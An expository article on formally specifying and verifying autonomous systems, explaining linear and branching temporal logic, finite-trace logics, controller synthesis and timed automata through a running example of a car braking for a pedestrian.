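# Temporal logic and hybrid automata for specifying autonomous systems, and the tradeoff between expressiveness and scalable verification

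## What it takes to verify an autonomous system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as its designers require. Chip makers rely on it routinely, and software engineers use it to find bugs and security holes. Researchers have since applied it to autonomous systems, which are machines that make decisions without a human operator, such as driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and household robots. Before proving anything, they must describe, in a language with exact rules, how the machine and its surroundings can behave and what the machine must do or must never do. The main languages are automata, which consist of states and transitions between them, and temporal logics, whose formulas specify when something has to hold (always, eventually, or until something else happens). These languages differ in how much they can express and in how much computation it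 takes to check descriptions written in them.

Testing is the usual alternative to formal verification. Tests and simulations cover only some of the situations a program can get into, so they can't be used to reason reliably about the whole program, as *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) points out. The faults they miss often lie in how components interact. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving vehicle whose planner produced a path with a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier. To protect the steering gear, the steering controller limited how fast it could turn the wheels at low speed, so the vehicle strayed from the path. A safety system then slowed the vehicle, which tightened the steering limit further, and the vehicle could end up stuttering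 in the middle of an intersection. Each component was simple and sensible on its own, but an unlucky choice of a few parameters made them work badly together, and tests that didn't include that turn would have missed the problem.

### Three inputs and three answers

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) reduces the verification problem to three inputs: a model of the system, S, a model of its environment, E, and a property, Φ. The verifier must determine whether S satisfies Φ when it operates in E. A "no" normally comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates Φ, and some tools support a "yes" with a proof that another program can check. Working tools also need a third answer, "unknown", for when they run out of time or memory or their approximations are too coarse to give a definite answer.

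A single braking manoeuvre is enough to show all three. A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when it detects a pedestrian 25 m ahead. The brakes take hold after 0.5 s and slow the car at 7.5 m/s². The distance it needs is

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 7.5) = 7.5 + 15 = 22.5 m,

so it comes to rest 2.5 s after detection, 2.5 m short of the pedestrian. The requirement is a gap of at least 2 m at all times. Here S consists of the speed, the delay and the deceleration. E is a pedestrian who stands still. Φ is the 2 m requirement, which Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, write in the general form

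□<sub>[0,∞)</sub> dist(vehicle, obstacle) ≥ d<sub>min</sub>,

where the box means "at every moment from now on" and d<sub>min</sub> is in this case 2 m. The answer is yes, with half a metre to spare. The proof is the sum above plus one observation: the gap only shrinks while the car moves, so it is smallest when the car stops.

If the pedestrian instead walks towards the car at 1 m/s, they cover the remaining 2.5 m in 2.5 s, and the gap reaches zero at the moment the car stops. The answer changes to no, with that run as the counterexample, even though the car is the same. E therefore has to be a separate input, because the claim that a car "is safe" has no definite truth value unless the environment is specified.

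### The basic vocabulary

A *model* is a mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings can behave, such as the braking equation with its motionless pedestrian. Any proof is about the model, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress that its conclusions do not automatically hold for the physical machine. If rain cuts the deceleration to 5 m/s², the car needs 30 m to stop and hits the pedestrian. The proof remains correct for the dry-road model but does not show that the car is safe on a wet road.

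A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, such as the 2 m formula. It is built from *predicates*, which are basic true-or-false statements about one state, such as "the gap is at least 2 m". Much of the literature calls them atomic propositions. A *trace* is one run of the system, recorded as a sequence of states or as signals over time. In the braking car's trace, the gap is 25 m at detection, 17.5 m when the brakes take hold, 6.25 m a second later and 2.5 m at rest. A system satisfies a specification when the specification permits every trace the system can produce. Some natural requirements don't fit this definition. For example, "the car takes the shortest possible route" can't be checked without comparing the route with the alternatives. Sogokon and colleagues classify such requirements as hyperproperties, which are properties of whole sets of traces.

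The standard discrete model is the *state-transition system*. It lists the possible states, the initial states, the actions, the transitions each action allows between states, and the predicates true in each state. A crude model of the car has four states (driving, waiting for the brakes, braking, stopped) and three actions, each leading from one state to the next. An action may have several possible outcomes, which modellers use to represent an environment the system does not control.

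The four states don't include distance, though, so to check the 2 m requirement an engineer has to divide the gap and the speed into cells. With cells of half a metre and half a metre per second, there are 50 gaps and 30 speeds, which with the four original states makes 6,000 combinations. A second pedestrian with a separate gap multiplies that by 50, to 300,000, and a third takes it to 15 million. Specialists call this growth *state explosion*, and it is common in practice. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a verification of a domestic assistant robot that needed about 10,000 MB of memory for each safety property.

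Requirements come in two kinds. A *safety* property requires that nothing bad ever happens, as with the 2 m gap, and a finite stretch of a trace is enough to show a violation. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the car driving on and reaching its destination. No finite stretch can show a violation of a liveness property, because the good event might still happen. Designers need both kinds, because a car that never leaves the garage satisfies every collision requirement. Engineers use the word "safety" more loosely. Sogokon and colleagues list strict deadlines, stability and the absence of oscillations among the requirements that practitioners treat as safety-critical, and some of these are technically liveness properties.

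A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm always halts with the right answer. It is decidable whether a finite state-transition system keeps the gap predicate true in every state it can reach, because a program can check every such state in turn. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe model safe. A program that simulates a thousand braking runs and reports "safe" because all of them kept the distance is unsound, since an untried run might fail to. Searching for a bad run this way is called *falsification*. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) treats falsification as a method related to verification that is good at finding bugs but offers weaker guarantees.

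An *over-approximation* is a set or model that includes every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. Suppose the engineers cannot promise a braking delay of exactly 0.5 s, so they write a model that allows any delay up to 0.53 s. The worst run in that model stops 2.05 m from the pedestrian, so the requirement holds for every run in it, including all those of the real car. If the model instead allows delays up to 0.6 s, the worst run stops 1 m away and violates the requirement. But if the real brakes never take more than 0.5 s, no real car will ever produce that run. The verifier must return "unknown" until someone tightens the model or shows that the bad run can really happen.

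Verifiers often have to over-approximate. Sogokon and colleagues explain that verification is in general undecidable for models with continuously changing quantities, and that in practice tools cannot compute exactly which states such a model will reach, even up to a fixed time limit. On an undecidable class of problems, a verifier that always halts and never gives a wrong yes or no must sometimes return "unknown". Over-approximation also causes false alarms. Seshia and colleagues expect an over-approximate model of rush-hour traffic to produce so many that verification would be useless.

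### Languages that describe and languages that require

Usually, an automaton describes the system and a logical formula states the requirement. An automaton suits description because it specifies which moves are possible from each state. Engineers can add clocks to it, or differential equations that change from state to state, as in hybrid automata. A formula suits requirements because it can leave out nearly everything about the system. The 2 m formula includes nothing about brakes, delays or speed, so it would apply unchanged to a car with a completely different controller.

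The division is a convention, and not all work follows it. Manganaris and colleagues present automata as a way to write requirements, where the automaton reads a trace step by step and accepts or rejects it. Model-checking tools commonly turn a temporal formula into such an automaton because it is easier to run against the model. Differential dynamic logic, which the computer scientist André Platzer introduced for systems with continuous motion, by contrast puts a small program describing the system inside the formula. When someone claims that one language is more expressive than another, it matters whether the added expressiveness is in the description of the car or in the requirement, because the two can make verification harder by very different amounts.

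### What researchers use

The best recent survey of practice is *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025), which covers work from 2007 to 2024. Searches of three academic databases returned 20,764 results, or 19,841 without duplicates. Only 428 of these, about 2 per cent, passed a filter that required the title, abstract or keywords to name a formal method, some form of autonomy and a physical platform. Closer screening reduced the number to 404 and then 292, and a full reading reduced it to 181.

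Of the 181 papers, 130 use *model checking*, in which a program compares every possible execution of a model with the specification. Other approaches are far less common, with 24 papers using runtime verification, which checks the specification while the system runs, and 18 using theorem proving, where a person and a program build a formal proof together. Luckcuck and Farrell, who also worked on the newer survey, led a smaller one in 2019 that examined 156 papers and kept 63.

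| Number of papers | Luckcuck and colleagues, 2007–2018 | Azaiez and colleagues, 2007–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | 63 | 181 |
| Model checking | 32 | 130 |
| Theorem proving | 3 | 18 |
| Runtime verification | 3 | 24 |
| System as a state-transition model | 33 | 117 |
| System as differential equations | only within hybrid approaches | 12 |
| Requirement in temporal logic | 27, including probabilistic | 90 |
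| Requirement in probabilistic temporal logic | no separate count | 21 |

In both surveys, model checking is by far the most common approach, systems are most often described with state-transition models, and requirements are most often written in temporal logic. The apparent rise of model checking, from half of the papers to 72 per cent, is less reliable. Azaiez and colleagues included "model checking", "theorem proving" and "runtime verification" in their search terms, and they warn that this may have favoured all three. They also call a comparison with the earlier survey "not straightforward", because the search terms and databases changed. They left out Springer's database, although Springer publishes many of the main formal-methods conferences, so papers from there could enter only through a capped Google Scholar search.

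A car's braking is continuous motion, most naturally described by a differential equation, but only 12 papers, about one in fifteen, describe their systems that way. Some of the others do account for time or chance, since the 2019 survey files timed automata and Markov chains under state-transition models and the new one probably does much the same. Still, most of this research verifies a discrete model of the robot. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest this is because model checkers run automatically and the idea of checking every state is easy to explain to people without training in formal methods. They also observe that researchers commonly divide a robot's surroundings into a grid because continuous elements are hard to model.

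Only 31 of the 181 papers apply formal methods to a component built with machine learning or a related technique, fewer than the place of such components in modern robots would suggest. The annual number has risen from a low base since 2018, but was still no more than six in 2024. Manganaris and colleagues remark that the 2019 survey left systems based on deep learning largely unexamined. Sogokon and colleagues report that formal specifications of any kind are not yet widespread in industry, where engineers still commonly describe the intended behaviour in carefully worded prose.

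Wongpiromsarn and colleagues advise designers to pick the most appropriate model for an application rather than the most expressive one, which implies that they see a drawback to expressiveness. The usual explanation is that each feature added to a language, such as exact timing, continuous motion or probability, gives the verifier more to rule out, until no algorithm is guaranteed to finish. Does the difficulty come from the richer language, or from the size and detail of the models that people write in it?

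## Temporal logic over discrete steps, on infinite and finite traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a good place to start on the tradeoff between expressiveness and scalable verification, because the computation needed to check a formula splits into a part that depends on the formula and a part that depends on the model. LTL treats time as a sequence of steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. It grew out of philosophy, where Arthur Prior developed a formal logic of past and future tense in the 1950s. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted this kind of logic for software. He was interested in programs such as operating systems, which are supposed to run forever and so can't be judged by their final output. His framework covered anything that changes in discrete steps, and one of his examples was "Robot driving programs". Formulas with explicit time variables could already express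 any dependence on time, but Pnueli thought they might be too powerful and make it hard to see which properties of time a proof needs, so he deliberately chose a weaker language.

### What LTL formulas mean

Pnueli's paper had only "always" and "eventually", and Vardi, in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, notes that "next" and "until" came later. The modern version starts from the later pair. Whether a formula holds depends on the trace and on a position i in it, which serves as "now". Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, gives these rules:

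- A predicate p holds at i if p is true in the state at i.
- ○φ ("next φ") holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

"Not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if–then" (→) have their usual meanings. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, is short for true U φ, and "always φ", written □φ, is short for ¬◇¬φ. Many papers write X, F and G for ○, ◇ and □. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0.

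Four requirements cover much of what robot designers ask for:

| Requirement | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | □(gap ≥ 2 m) | The gap is never less than 2 m |
| Reach | ◇destination | The car gets there at some point |
| Respond | □(detected → ◇stopped) | Whenever the car detects a pedestrian, it later stops |
| Patrol | □◇depot ∧ □◇gate | The robot visits both places again and again, forever |

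In the patrol formula, □◇ means that at every step another visit is still to come, so the robot makes infinitely many visits. If one visit to each place is enough, ◇depot ∧ ◇gate is sufficient. Sogokon and colleagues use a formula of this kind for a robot that must inspect every window on a floor.

The respond formula puts no limit on the delay, so a car that stops an hour after detecting the pedestrian satisfies it. Pnueli set aside whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds. LTL can count steps, but clumsily. Specifying the car's 2.5 s stop takes five nested "next" operators with half-second steps and 2,500 with millisecond steps. This is one reason for the timed logics in the next section.

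### Branching futures

"The robot can always get back to its charger" is a requirement about what the robot could do, whereas an LTL formula describes only what happens along each trace. In 1958, Saul Kripke suggested to Prior that time might be better represented as a tree, in which each moment can have several possible next moments. Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, applies that idea to programs by pairing each temporal operator with A ("on every path from here") or E ("on at least one path from here"). The charger requirement becomes AG EF charger, meaning that from every state the robot can reach, some path leads to the charger.

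Sogokon and colleagues give this form as one that LTL cannot express. Suppose a robot in a corridor can either stay there forever or go to the charger. It satisfies AG EF charger. If the charger room is locked, the robot can only stay in the corridor and no longer satisfies the requirement. But its one remaining trace was already a trace of the unlocked system, so any LTL formula that holds for all traces of the unlocked system also holds for the locked one. Therefore no LTL formula can express the requirement. Tripakis (2019), in *Temporal logic, CTL*, makes the same point about "it is possible to recover from any fault", which nobody can judge from a single trace.

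CTL can't express some properties either, such as the LTL formula ◇□charger, which means that the robot eventually stays at the charger forever. The closest CTL formula, AF AG charger, is too strict. For example, a robot might start at the charger and either stay forever or, at some step, make one trip and then return for good. Every trace ends in a permanent stay, so the LTL formula holds. But on the trace where the robot never leaves, a trip remains possible at every step, so there is no point after which all paths stay at the charger, and the CTL formula fails. A larger logic, CTL*, includes both LTL and CTL.

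### Checking a formula step by step

The standard method for LTL, which Vardi developed with Pierre Wolper in the 1980s, turns the formula into a *Büchi automaton*, a finite automaton that reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if some run over it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The method searches for a trace of the model that violates the requirement.

An example is a braking controller with three states, Cruise, Brake and Halt, that starts in Cruise. It can stay in any state or move from Cruise to Brake, from Brake to Halt, and from Halt back to Cruise. The predicate *detected* is true only in Brake, and *stopped* only in Halt. The requirement is the respond formula, □(detected → ◇stopped).

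The first step is to negate the requirement, which gives ◇(detected ∧ □¬stopped). This formula is true if the car detects a pedestrian at some point and never stops from then on.

The second step is to build a two-state Büchi automaton for the negated formula. The automaton starts in q0 and can stay there whatever it reads. When *detected* is true and *stopped* is false, it can also move to the accepting state q1, which represents a guess that the car will never stop. It stays in q1 as long as *stopped* is false. If *stopped* becomes true, the guess was wrong, and the run ends because q1 has no transition for that case.

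The third step combines the controller and the automaton into a *product*, whose states are pairs. At each step the automaton reads the predicates of the state the controller is leaving. Of the six possible pairs, five are reachable:

| Pair | Pairs that can follow |
|---|---|
| (Cruise, q0) | (Cruise, q0), (Brake, q0) |
| (Brake, q0) | (Brake, q0), (Halt, q0), (Brake, q1), (Halt, q1) |
| (Halt, q0) | (Halt, q0), (Cruise, q0) |
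| (Brake, q1) | (Brake, q1), (Halt, q1) |
| (Halt, q1) | none |

Finally, the checker searches for a reachable cycle through an accepting pair. Since the product is finite, a run that visits accepting pairs infinitely often must repeat one of them, so a bad trace exists exactly when there is such a cycle. Here (Brake, q1) leads back to itself, so the checker reports that the property fails and returns the counterexample Cruise, Brake, Brake, with Brake repeating forever.

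No real car stays in Brake forever. The car from the braking example is at rest 2 s after the brakes take hold, but the three states leave out speed, so the model includes this impossible run. An engineer can add speed to the model, which increases the number of states, or configure the checker to ignore runs that stay in Brake forever. Restrictions that exclude runs in this way are called *fairness constraints*. With this constraint, no accepting cycle remains and the answer becomes "yes", but someone must justify the constraint from the physics of the brakes.

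Pnueli's paper already contained a direct check for requirements of this form, which deletes every state where *stopped* is true and then looks for an infinite run from a state where *detected* is true. On the three-state controller, it finds the same endless braking. The automaton method has the advantage of working for every LTL formula. It negates the formula before building the automaton because negation adds only one symbol, while complementing an automaton built for the requirement is itself exponential.

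### What checking costs

For a model of size m and a formula of size n, Vardi gives the model-checking time as m · 2<sup>O(n)</sup> for LTL and O(mn) for CTL. The exponential for LTL comes from the automaton, because each of its states records, broadly, which parts of the formula still have to come true, and n parts have up to 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. LTL model checking is also *PSPACE-complete*, which means that it can be done with memory polynomial in the size of the input and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. All known algorithms for it take exponential time in the worst case.

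CTL looks better on these figures, but Vardi calls its computational advantage "perhaps illusory", arguing that in many settings checking linear-time formulas is no harder and often easier. He also considers CTL unintuitive and incompatible with semi-formal verification, which mixes proof with testing. Vardi co-invented the automaton method, so he is not neutral. However, he reports in his history that engineers at Intel also found CTL not expressive enough, and in his slides he quotes a 2009 email in which Clarke, CTL's co-inventor, no longer wanted to be considered "a proponent of Branching Time Logic".

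Usually n is small. The respond formula needed an automaton with only two states. The trouble is m, because it measures the full graph of states, not the program or circuit that generates it. A circuit with k bits of memory can have 2<sup>k</sup> states, and components that run in parallel multiply their states, as the extra pedestrians did in the braking model. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe how a driving planner that starts as a machine with fewer than five states can grow, as engineers patch corner cases, into three interacting machines with more than 20 states each, which gives over 8,000 combinations. Alice, a driverless van that the California Institute of Technology entered in a 2007 race, ran about 25 programs at once (Wongpiromsarn, 2010, *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems*). If each program had only four states, there would be 4<sup>25</sup>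 combinations, or about 10<sup>15</sup>.

Model checkers can postpone this state explosion. Symbolic ones such as SMV store sets of states as compact decision diagrams instead of listing every state. Others, such as Spin, generate the product piece by piece and can stop at the first bad cycle. Both approaches have made much larger models checkable, but the state explosion can still occur in the worst case.

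First-order logic with an ordering on the steps, which has formulas such as "for every step x there is a later step y", can express exactly the same properties of traces as LTL. Deciding whether an LTL formula is satisfiable (whether any trace makes it true) is PSPACE-complete, but the same problem for first-order logic is *nonelementary*, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. The complexity differs because first-order logic can state some properties much more briefly, so translating a first-order formula into LTL can make it enormously longer.

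Some extensions of LTL also add expressiveness without raising the complexity class. LTL cannot express "p holds at every even-numbered step", though Büchi automata can recognise it. Adding regular expressions or automata to LTL gives it the same expressive power as Büchi automata, and satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete. Intel's engineers wanted more than LTL, and the company's language ForSpec, released in 2000, added regular expressions. So for discrete-time model checking, a more expressive language doesn't necessarily require more computation, and the size of the model is usually the bigger problem.

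### When the trace ends

Deliveries end, flights land and log files have a last line. Researchers in AI planning had long applied LTL formulas to finite traces with little discussion of what this changed. In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, worked out the differences. Their LTLf has the same syntax as LTL, but positions run from 0 to a final position, last, and two rules change:

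- ○φ holds at i only if i < last and φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at i only if ψ holds at some j with i ≤ j ≤ last, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

"Always" now means until the end of the trace, and "eventually" means by the end.

On a finite trace, □◇depot must also hold at the final step, which has no steps after it, so the robot must be at the depot when the trace ends. Ending there is also sufficient, because every earlier step then has a depot visit ahead of it. For the same reason, ◇□depot means "at the depot at the end", so the two formulas are equivalent on finite traces, although their meanings are very different on infinite ones. The full patrol formula, □◇depot ∧ □◇gate, requires the robot to finish in two places at once, so no finite trace can satisfy it. A designer who wants a round trip can instead write ◇(depot ∧ ◇(gate ∧ ◇depot)).

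The response formula keeps more of its meaning on finite traces, since it still requires a stop after each detection and before the trace ends. The formula □(detected → ○braking), however, fails on a trace that ends at the moment of detection, because ○braking requires a next step. If the designer wants such a trace to pass, they can replace ○braking with ¬○¬braking, which means that if there is a next step, the car brakes in it.

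Finite traces also make the automata simpler. An ordinary finite automaton accepts if its run ends in an accepting state, so the checker only has to find a path to such a state, rather than a cycle. Satisfiability is still PSPACE-complete for LTLf, as it is for LTL. De Giacomo and Vardi prove hardness by encoding a robot-style planning problem as a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a plan exists. Their extension, LDLf, adds regular expressions and can state properties such as "the trace has even length", and its satisfiability problem is also PSPACE-complete.

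### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A runtime monitor has access only to a prefix, the part of the trace that has happened so far. For an LTL requirement on infinite traces, its verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "not yet known" otherwise.

In the braking run, the gap is 6.25 m at 1.5 s after detection, and the car is at rest with a gap of 2.5 m at 2.5 s. The last column below uses LTLf, with the trace ending when the car stops.

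| Formula | At 1.5 s | At 2.5 s | If the trace ends at 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(gap ≥ 2 m) | not yet known | not yet known | true |
| □(gap ≥ 5 m) | not yet known | false | false |
| ◇stopped | not yet known | true | true |
| □(detected → ◇stopped) | not yet known | not yet known | true |

The monitor considers all continuations, including physically impossible ones, because it has the formula and the prefix but no model of the car. It can report a violation of an avoid requirement as soon as one occurs, but it can't confirm the requirement while the run continues. The respond formula never gets a definite verdict on an unfinished run, because the car might still stop for a pedestrian it hasn't yet stopped for, or might fail to stop for the next one. A monitor can reach a verdict on such a requirement only if the requirement has a deadline or the trace ends.

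### Building the controller from the formula

In *synthesis*, a program constructs a controller that satisfies the specification. Alonzo Church posed the problem for circuits in 1957. The problem is a game between the environment and the controller. At each step, the environment sets the predicates it controls, such as where the pedestrian is, and the controller sets its own, such as whether to brake. The controller wins if the formula holds whatever the environment does. The program returns a winning strategy or shows that none exists.

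A car that cannot reverse cannot guarantee □(gap ≥ 2 m), because a pedestrian can walk up to it while it is stationary. The designer has to add an assumption about the pedestrian, as in □(pedestrian stands still) → □(gap ≥ 2 m).

De Giacomo and Vardi (2015), in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, show that synthesis for LTLf is complete for doubly exponential time, as it is for LTL. Converting the formula into an automaton can increase its size exponentially. The resulting automaton may be nondeterministic, as the one above is in its move to q1, but a controller has to act without knowing the future. The program must therefore make the automaton deterministic, which can cause a second exponential increase. In the worst case, a formula with ten parts could produce about 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 states after the first conversion and 2<sup>1,024</sup>, a number with 309 digits, after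 the second. The finite-trace problem is still simpler to solve in practice, because the controller only has to steer the deterministic automaton into an accepting state.

Robot planners often avoid the double exponential by using a fragment called *generalized reactivity of rank 1*, or GR(1). A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment satisfies its rules, the controller satisfies its own". Each side's rules can fix the initial state, restrict which steps are allowed and require certain predicates to hold infinitely often. Patrol fits this form directly. Respond fits with one extra bit of memory, *pending*, which becomes true when the car detects a pedestrian and false when the car stops. The requirement is then □◇¬pending.

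Synthesis for GR(1) takes time polynomial in the number of states of the game, so restricting the language reduces running time much more in synthesis than in model checking. But the game has a state for each combination of predicate values, and k predicates can produce 2<sup>k</sup> combinations, so restricting the language does not prevent state explosion.

Wongpiromsarn ran into this problem when applying synthesis to urban driving. Thousands of hours of simulation and over 300 miles of field testing had not revealed the fault that made the vehicle Alice stutter in the intersection. In the resulting design, a synthesised discrete planner chooses the moves and a continuous controller carries them out. To limit computation, the planner works over a short horizon and replans as the vehicle advances. A road of 40 cells, each either free or blocked, has 40 × 2<sup>40</sup> (about 44 trillion)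 combinations of car position and obstacles. A window of five cells has 5 × 2<sup>5</sup> = 160. The guarantee carries over to the whole road only if each short plan ends where the next can begin and brings the car closer to its goal. If the designer can't find a way to divide the road that meets these conditions, the method fails, even when a controller for the whole road exists.

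## Adding clocks: timed automata and metric temporal logic

The car must brake soon enough to keep its distance, so its designers need to require that braking starts within 0.5 s of detection. LTL can express this only if time is divided into fixed steps, which makes the requirement imprecise. Suppose a digital clock ticks every 0.1 s and the trace records only the latest tick for each event. Two events recorded five ticks apart may be anywhere from just over 0.4 s to just under 0.6 s apart. A delay of 0.59 s can therefore satisfy a "within five ticks" formula, even though it leaves a gap of only 1.15 m. Alur, Feder and Henzinger describe the same effect in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* (1996) and look for a logic that avoids it.

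Finer ticks shrink the error, but for some systems no tick is fine enough. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, give an example in which event a happens at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, and event b follows each a after an ever shorter delay, such as 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. If every event must fall on a multiple of some fixed step, the delays can't keep shrinking, and a model of this system has no runs. Alur and Dill therefore use *dense time*, in which there is always another moment between any two.

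### An automaton with clocks

A *timed automaton* is a finite automaton with a finite set of clocks, which are real-valued variables that all advance at rate 1. Its discrete states are usually called locations. Three kinds of annotation refer to the clocks:

- A *guard* on a transition compares clocks with constants, and the automaton can take the transition only when the guard is true.
- A *reset* on a transition sets some of the clocks back to 0.
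- An *invariant* on a location is a condition that must stay true for as long as the automaton remains there.

Alur and Dill's 1994 definition has guards and resets but no invariants, which are clock constraints on locations. Alur and colleagues' version includes them, as does UPPAAL, the most widely used tool for timed automata. According to the *uppaal tutorial*, a state consists of a location and a value for every clock. The state changes either when time passes, which advances every clock by the same amount, or when the automaton takes an instantaneous transition.

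The braking car needs two clocks. Clock x times the current phase, and clock y times the whole manoeuvre from detection.

| Location | Invariant | Transition out |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | none | to Waiting at detection, resetting x and y |
| Waiting | x ≤ 0.5 | to Braking at any time, resetting x |
| Braking | x ≤ 2 | to Stopped when x = 2 |
| Stopped | none | none |

The constant 2 is the braking time in seconds, 15 / 7.5. In one run, the car detects the pedestrian 3.2 s after the start and the brakes take the full half second:

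| Time | Event | Location afterwards | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | start | Cruise | 0 | 0 |
| 3.2 s | detection | Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| 3.7 s | brakes take hold | Braking | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5.7 s | car comes to rest | Stopped | 2 | 2.5 |

The invariant on Waiting forces the car to brake in time. A guard of x ≤ 0.5 on the transition out of Waiting would only allow it to, because the automaton could also stay in Waiting until the deadline had passed and then remain there forever. The invariant on Braking likewise rules out endless braking, which the untimed controller needed a fairness constraint to exclude. Alur and colleagues remark that concrete timing can usually replace fairness. But the invariants, like the fairness constraint, are assumptions that someone has to justify.

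### From infinitely many clock values to finitely many regions

To check that the car is always at rest within 2.5 s of detection, an engineer can add a location called Late and a transition to it from Braking with the guard y > 2.5. The requirement holds if no run reaches Late. A checker can't try every state, because the clocks have infinitely many possible values. Alur and Dill solve this by grouping clock values from which the automaton can follow the same sequences of transitions.

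Their method first rescales time so that all constants are whole numbers. Here the constants are 0.5, 2 and 2.5, so measuring time in half seconds gives 1, 4 and 5. For each clock x, let c<sub>x</sub> be the largest constant that the automaton compares it with. Two assignments of values to the clocks are equivalent if they meet all of these conditions:

- Each clock x either has the same integer part in both assignments or exceeds c<sub>x</sub> in both.
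- Each clock that does not exceed its largest constant is a whole number in both assignments or in neither.
- For any two clocks that do not exceed their largest constants, the fractional parts are in the same order in both assignments.

An equivalence class is called a *region*. The integer parts of the clocks and which clocks are whole numbers determine which guards are true. The order of the fractional parts determines which clock will reach its next whole number first. For example, x = 0.3, y = 0.7 is in the same region as x = 0.1, y = 0.2, because y reaches 1 first in both cases. With x = 0.7, y = 0.3, x reaches 1 first, so a transition with guard x = 1 may become available before one with guard y = 1. Once a clock has passed its largest constant, its exact value no longer affects any guard.

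The automaton can make the same transitions and pass through the same sequence of regions from equivalent clock values. The checker can therefore replace the infinite state space with a finite graph, whose nodes are pairs of a location and a region, and search that graph. In Waiting, where x and y are always equal, the checker needs to consider only three regions: both clocks are 0, both are strictly between 0 and 1, or both are 1.

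For n clocks, the number of regions is at most

n! · 2<sup>n</sup> · ∏(2c<sub>x</sub> + 2).

The factor 2c<sub>x</sub> + 2 counts the c<sub>x</sub> + 1 whole numbers from 0 to c<sub>x</sub>, the c<sub>x</sub> gaps between them and everything beyond. The factor n! covers the possible orders of the fractional parts, and 2<sup>n</sup> allows for ties between neighbours in that order. Three clocks with largest constant 10 give

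3! · 2³ · 22³ = 6 × 8 × 10,648 = 511,104.

This is only an upper bound, since it counts many regions more than once. A direct count for the same three clocks gives 29,848. Still, the numbers grow quickly. A fourth clock with the same constant raises the bound to about 90 million. More precise constants also raise the bound. For the braking automaton, it is 2! · 2² · 10 · 12 = 960 regions per location. If the delay limit changes from 0.5 s to 0.53 s, and the limit for the whole stop from 2.5 s to 2.53 s, the time unit has to shrink to a hundredth of a second, and the bound rises to 2! · 2² · 402 · 508, or about 1.6 million.

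Reachability for timed automata is PSPACE-complete, like LTL model checking, so adding clocks does not move the problem into a harder complexity class. Alur and Dill point out that reachability remains PSPACE-complete even if clocks take only whole-number values, so the difficulty does not come from dense time.

### Zones

Regions prove that an algorithm exists. But in *Zone-based verification of timed automata*, a survey of the algorithms behind current tools, Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues (2022) consider regions useless in practice because there are exponentially many. Tools use *zones* instead. A zone is a set of clock values defined by bounds on individual clocks and on differences between two clocks, and a single zone can cover a huge number of regions.

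The proof that the car is never late needs very few zones. The automaton enters Waiting with x = y = 0. Letting time pass up to the invariant gives the zone x = y ≤ 0.5. The transition to Braking resets x, which leaves x = 0 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5. Letting time pass again, up to x ≤ 2, gives

0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ y − x ≤ 0.5.

Adding the two upper bounds gives y ≤ 2.5. The guard on the transition to Late requires y > 2.5, so no state in the zone can take that transition, and Late is unreachable. Changing the delay limit to 0.53 s changes a number in this calculation but adds no zones.

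A computer stores a zone as a *difference bound matrix*, which has one row and column for each clock and one more for the constant 0. Each entry is an upper bound on the difference between two clocks, or between a clock and 0. Deriving y ≤ 2.5 from the other bounds is a shortest-path calculation on this matrix, which takes time proportional to n³ for n clocks. Most other operations take less time.

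With zones, unlike regions, the search may never finish, because a loop in the automaton can keep producing new zones. UPPAAL, whose development began in 1995, avoids this by *extrapolation*, which enlarges each zone to one from a finite collection. A poorly chosen enlargement could make an unreachable location look reachable. TChecker, a newer open-source tool, leaves the zones as they are and stops exploring a zone when one it has already found allows all the same behaviour.

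### Timed models of vehicles and robots

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) uses UPPAAL to analyse a platoon, a line of vehicles that automatically follow a leader. The model consists of the leader and three vehicles, each with a software agent that makes its decisions. Adjusting the spacing and closing up to the vehicle in front each take between 5 and 15 time units. A lane change can fail to finish in time. The properties include whether a request to join always leads to an increase in spacing, and whether the vehicle finishes joining within the expected interval. UPPAAL took less than 3 seconds to verify them. This is encouraging, but the platoon is small and the model represents each manoeuvre only as a duration, without positions or speeds.

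Timed automata can also help justify an assumption such as the car's half-second limit. Many robots run on ROS 2, a software framework in which functions called callbacks react to timers and incoming messages. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes reusable UPPAAL templates by Dust and colleagues for checking how long a callback can be delayed and whether message buffers can overflow. A later version includes multi-threaded execution and the operating system's scheduling, which can also delay a callback.

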